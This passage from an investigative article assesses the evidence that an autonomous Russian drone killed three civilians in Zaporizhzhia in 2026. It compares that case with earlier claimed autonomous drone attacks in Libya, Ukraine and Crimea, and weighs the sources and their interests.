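Even if Moscow answered frankly, the crew that launched the fatal drone probably couldn't say what it did over the petrol station. The Conflict Intelligence Team points out that a drone that sends nothing back leaves its commanders without pictures or flight data. The crew could still say what software the drone carried and what target, if any, they had entered.

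### The June interceptions

The most complete corroboration outside the New York Times article covers the weeks before the deaths. On 8 July, sUAS News reported that Ukrainian forces had first shot down Molniyas "equipped with artificial intelligence elements" in late June, near Zaporizhzhia. It named the units involved, including the city's police, an interceptor division of the 39th Anti-Aircraft Missile Regiment, and a National Guard brigade. According to Ukraine, Meduza reports, the tests began in May, so Ukrainian crews seem to have needed several weeks to shoot down one of these drones, or to recognise that they had done so.

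These reports appeared more than six weeks before the newspaper's article, so they don't derive from it. But they come from the Ukrainian security forces, and some of the units may work under Minaiev or alongside him. General Cherry, which makes the interceptor drones, also had a commercial interest in reports of a drone that can't be jammed and that only an interceptor can stop. The company supplied video of an interception, had reached the final stage of a Pentagon drone programme, and had agreed to manufacture one of its interceptors in New Hampshire, Euromaidan Press reports.

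The interceptions support the claim that unusual Molniyas were flying near the city in June, but they are much weaker evidence about who chose the targets. sUAS News cites soldiers who say that the drones fly autonomously and are hard to detect, both of which a crew could learn by chasing one. Euromaidan Press goes further and states that the drone navigates, searches for targets and carries out the final attack by itself.

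Beskrestnov had listed the same three functions in the same order in his forecast of 1 July. By 7 July he was telling Radio NV that the drones could find the target they needed and attack it, and that he thought the Russians had succeeded in training their neural network. The description that Euromaidan Press printed two days later looks more like a retelling of one specialist's developing view than a separate confirmation.

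Both outlets name the 50th Varyag brigade, a Russian drone unit, as the likely operator, working alongside another unit called Rubicon. sUAS News attributes this to "preliminary data" and Euromaidan Press to preliminary Ukrainian assessments. Neither explains how the brigade was identified or connects it to the attack of 6 July. If the attribution is correct, investigators could look for the people in the brigade who prepared the drone and entered its route.

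### The November study of Russian developers

Molfar and AIN investigated who in Russia develops this kind of guidance. In their study, published in November, they report that Alexei Florov, a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros, told Russia's defence ministry in 2023 about talks with Stanislav Ashmanov's team on a guidance system for FPV drones, small aircraft that an operator flies through an onboard camera. They also trace the work of Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. In 2022 he was discussing drone cameras, real-time image processing and navigation without GPS. He was later named on patents for recognising military equipment automatically, searching for objects by their images, and guiding aircraft.

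This part of the study doesn't depend on anything recovered in Zaporizhzhia. It makes the reported design more believable because it shows that Russian engineers worked for years on the separate abilities such a drone would need. But it doesn't establish who wrote the Molniyas' code. Talks about FPV drones may not have led to anything, and software that recognises armoured vehicles would need retraining to recognise a propane tank.

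The study describes visual navigation, and software that keeps a drone on a target, as technology Russia already uses. For drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets, which matter most here, the study is less independent because it cites Ukrainian intelligence.

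## Was this the first time, and how good was the evidence in earlier cases?

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, The Insider reports. Her claim is narrow. It would still hold if a Ukrainian or Turkish drone had killed someone earlier, or if an earlier Russian drone had killed soldiers or only injured civilians. It would also hold if there had been an earlier death that nobody investigated, because she said "documented".

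Other versions of the claim are broader. Ruberry wrote in a summary for Semafor that experts believed these were the first deaths of any kind that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the attack among the first confirmed cases in any war of AI using lethal force without real-time human oversight.

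Only one earlier weapon could disprove Bondar's version, because the other candidates were not Russian. That weapon is the V2U.

### The V2U and the market at Velykyi Burluk

The V2U is a small winged attack drone with a three-kilogram warhead. According to Mezha Media's *New threat* (2025), Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who later described the Molniyas without antennas, said it was first used in Sumy in February 2025. By mid-May he was reporting 30 to 50 sorties a day across three parts of the front.

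Claims that the V2U picked its own targets soon followed. On 2 June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described a Russian drone that matches the V2U, without using that name. The drone reportedly detected, classified and selected targets, and needed no operator to authorise the strike. A week later, Ukrainian military intelligence called the V2U's ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" its key feature, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025).

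A statement Beskrestnov made that September challenges Bondar's claim. Mezha Media's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* gives the statement in translation. He reported that at least three V2Us had been found without a modem, so the drone now had no communication channel. He warned that such a drone could fly alone along a road or railway looking for a target, and said there had already been "cases when a drone attacked a crowd of people in a market".

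If a V2U without a modem killed shoppers in 2025, the Zaporizhzhia attack was not the first of its kind. But Beskrestnov didn't mention any deaths, name the market, give a date, or say whether the drone had a modem.

He was probably thinking of Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. On 24 May 2025 he had reported an attempted strike there. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) summarises his report. Seven V2Us formed a circle above the village, then reportedly dived at a cluster of cars and people in the marketplace. One drone had colourful markings on its wings, which he thought helped the drones recognise each other. The summary mentions no casualties.

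Nobody can preset a drone to hit a particular shopper, so a dive at a crowd is better evidence of target selection in flight than a dive at a propane tank. The circling also looks like a search. But planners could have entered the marketplace's position and sent the drones on a busy day, in which case the drones came down on the crowd without selecting it.

The drones could also have had an operator. Earlier that month, Beskrestnov himself had described the V2U as controlled over LTE, the mobile data network. The V2Us that Ukrainian military intelligence took apart had a modem that worked with a Ukrainian SIM card, and an operator could use the modem to fly the drone onto a target by hand, according to Calibre Defence. Seven drones circling a village could have been searching on their own or waiting for an operator to pick a target.

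The versions without a modem came to light about four months later. The dates suggest that the new version did not carry out the market attacks, or at least not the one in May, although Beskrestnov mentioned the version and the attacks together in his September statement.

Drones hit the same market again on the evening of 22 July. Balachuk (2025), in *Russians hit Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv Oblast with drones*, relayed the emergency service's report of a fire across about 500 square metres of shops. One woman was injured. The service did not identify the type of drone in the statement she quotes. This attack was closer in time to when the version without a modem appeared, and it may be why Beskrestnov wrote of "cases" in the plural. Even if V2Us carried it out with no operator, it would be an earlier case of injury, not death.

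Another entry in the incident database, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), could mislead anyone looking for a precedent. It lists death among the harms, but its summary mentions only attacks on groups of people, "including at markets". The entry is machine-written and adds no evidence to the Ukrainian news reports it draws on, which date from late September, the same week as Beskrestnov's statement.

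So the V2U doesn't disprove Bondar's claim, but it makes me doubt that Zaporizhzhia was the first such death in fact.

At 30 to 50 sorties a day, Russia would have launched roughly 900 to 1,500 V2Us in a month. Some of them very probably killed people, and some of the drones that did may have had no operator. But investigators rarely identify the model of drone that killed someone near the front, let alone whether a person was steering it.

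The V2U's hardware is better documented in public than the Molniya's. Ukrainian military intelligence published details of its parts, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a 128-gigabyte drive that could hold ground images and a downward-facing laser sensor that could help the drone match the terrain below. The software is less clear. Mezha Media reports that military intelligence judged that the drone "probably" used computer vision to navigate, which sounds like an inference from the parts. CSIS later named the detector, so somebody may have read the files since, but the accounts of the drone don't list its target classes.

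That list would matter a great deal for the market attacks. Calibre Defence points out that a detector can learn to recognise armoured vehicles fairly easily, because little else looks like them. But soldiers near the front often travel in civilian cars, and a drone can't tell whose car it is unless it sees people in uniform getting in. If the developers had trained the V2U to attack cars, it would have found many targets at any village market.

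The V2U later regained a radio link. In February 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Russia was fitting V2Us with Chinese mesh modems, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems into V2U Strike Drones*. Within about a year, the same model had flown with a phone modem, with no modem and with a mesh radio. So knowing that a V2U carried out an attack doesn't establish whether an operator could have chosen the target.

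### Libya, 2020

Earlier possible cases complicate the broader claim that Zaporizhzhia was among the first autonomous killings anywhere. In March 2021 a United Nations Panel of Experts, which monitored the arms embargo on Libya, reported on fighting there in 2020. Forces backed by Turkey had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya. The panel wrote that the Turkish-backed forces had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, as an example.

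The panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. This describes what the weapons could do, but the panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or attribute a death to one. Many news stories still presented the panel's account as the first case of a drone hunting down a person by itself. The manufacturer, STM, maintained that an operator had to choose the target.

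The phrase "without a data connection" could also describe a drone that guides itself to a target an operator has already marked. To show that the Kargu-2 had done more than this, the panel would have needed the drone's software or a flight record, and it published neither.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The next claim came from the Ukrainian side, which launched the drones. In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters against Russian positions near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The drones were in what the reports call "Terminator mode", with no connection to an operator and no video, and Kokhanovskyy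 said that "everything it sees will be killed."

People then flew ordinary piloted drones over the area to see what had happened. They found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published five days before the New York Times article, calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) considers confirmation unlikely. Retellings have made the claim sound more certain. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) changes "a couple" of dead soldiers to two and describes the manufacturer as "confirming" the deaths, although he had reported them himself.

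The piloted drones could only show the result of the attack, not the attack itself. Artillery and piloted drones were killing soldiers around Bakhmut every day in 2024, so something else could have hit the men or the truck. Pictures of the area from just before the launch would help to rule this out, but the accounts don't mention any. Ten drones also seem to have hit very little. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* took the test as a sign that keeping people in the loop was more effective militarily.

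Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in drone autonomy. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only for the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy. But his story was awkward for his own government, because those rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. He may also have known first-hand how the drones were set up, which nobody on the Ukrainian side can know about the Zaporizhzhia drone. The flight is quite believable. The deaths are plausible, but there is little evidence for them.

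If the account is true, a drone killed people autonomously before Zaporizhzhia. Bondar's claim would still hold, because that drone was Ukrainian and the people it killed were soldiers.

### Ukraine's other systems

The Bumblebee, a drone that Ukrainian units used during 2025, is a weaker candidate. Charter 97's *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026), a summary of an earlier New York Times article, reports that it flew thousands of sorties and that, once locked onto a target, it can continue an attack after losing contact with its operator. That is operator-locked guidance if the operator picked the target, and the summary describes no attack in which the drone picked its own. The developers insist that people remain part of the decision, although the summary adds that full autonomy is already technically possible.

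A drone can hit something nobody chose even after an operator has locked it onto a target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. If someone had been standing there, a software error would have determined who died. It would be odd to call that autonomous target selection, since a person had picked the vehicle and the software lost it. But a search for the first death in which software determined what a drone hit could turn up accidents like this from well before any of the better-known cases.

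In late May 2025, a Ukrainian startup announced the first autonomous missions of the GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two smaller attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Mykhailo Fedorov, later Ukraine's defence minister, said that a mothership of this kind could by itself find, identify and strike targets, including aircraft and air defences. The Institute for the Study of War judged at the time that it was unclear how autonomous the drone was. The announcements described what the drone could do and a trial against Russian targets, and the institute's account of them includes no deaths.

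Fedorov also said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems that select targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza adds that no deaths from those attacks have been reported. As a former defence minister, Fedorov is a more authoritative source than a drone maker speaking about his own industry, so his remark is good evidence that the programme exists.

The lack of reported deaths is weaker evidence that nobody has died. Russia controls the ground in Crimea, so Ukrainian investigators can't examine what their drones hit. Russian investigators could recover the wreckage, but they would have to work out that no operator was involved, as Ukrainian investigators did in Zaporizhzhia, and Moscow would have to publish the finding.

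Ukraine's rules make the tests harder to interpret. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the final stage. Tom's Hardware reports that officials were discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rules. The Crimea tests may be exempt, or "select" may mean that the software proposes a target and a person approves it. Meduza's account is too short to tell which.

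### How the evidence compares

| Case | Hardware recovered | Software read | Radio evidence | Deaths confirmed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | No examination of its computer published | None published | None published | None attributed to an autonomous attack | The UN panel was an outside body, but did not show which mode the drones used |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, about 2024 | None shown | None shown | The drone maker's word that there was no link | "A couple of soldiers", by his account | None reported |
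| Bumblebee, 2025 | Not needed, since Ukraine operates it | None reported | Can attack after losing its link | None reported from a target it chose itself | None reported for autonomous selection |
| V2U, 2025 | Yes, with many parts published | A detector reportedly identified, but no target classes | Early ones had a phone modem; at least three later ones had none | None reported in the market attacks | Foreign analysts, working from Ukrainian findings |
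| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | None shown | None shown | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Yes, though not shown for the fatal drone | Yes, by Ukrainian experts | No antenna on recovered drones; a silent group | Three people, all named | Reporters saw two other drones; Nvidia identified the computers |

Zaporizhzhia has the best evidence of these cases, mainly because several kinds of evidence come from one city over a few weeks. The evidence for Bakhmut is one man's account, and for Libya it is a few sentences about what a weapon could do.

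The V2U is the closest earlier case. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could usefully publish a parts list like the one available for the V2U. However, the V2U case includes no documented death, and investigators have not tied any attack to a version without a modem.

These two cases are not fully independent, because Beskrestnov is a leading source for both. His experience with the V2U probably helped him notice the Molniyas without antennas sooner, but it may also have made him quicker to conclude that they worked the same way.

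The V2U's modems have changed, so drones of the same model can differ in the part that determines whether a person could have chosen the target. The fatal drone in Zaporizhzhia could have differed from the recovered Molniyas in the same way.

No published record from the six cases shows a drone selecting the person or object it then hit. Small Wars Journal notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an attack harder to investigate and easier to deny. The people who launched the quadcopters near Bakhmut could know how they had set them up, but had to go and look to find out what they had hit. Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia know who died, but have had to reconstruct the drone's instructions from other aircraft.

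This also affects which case is documented first. Zaporizhzhia had rescue crews, air-defence monitors and forensic experts within reach of the wreckage, and several of the drones failed to explode. An identical attack on a trench or an isolated farm would probably have been recorded as an ordinary drone strike. Anyone looking for an earlier case could start with the three V2Us that Beskrestnov found without modems, and check where each came down and whether anybody died in attacks nearby.
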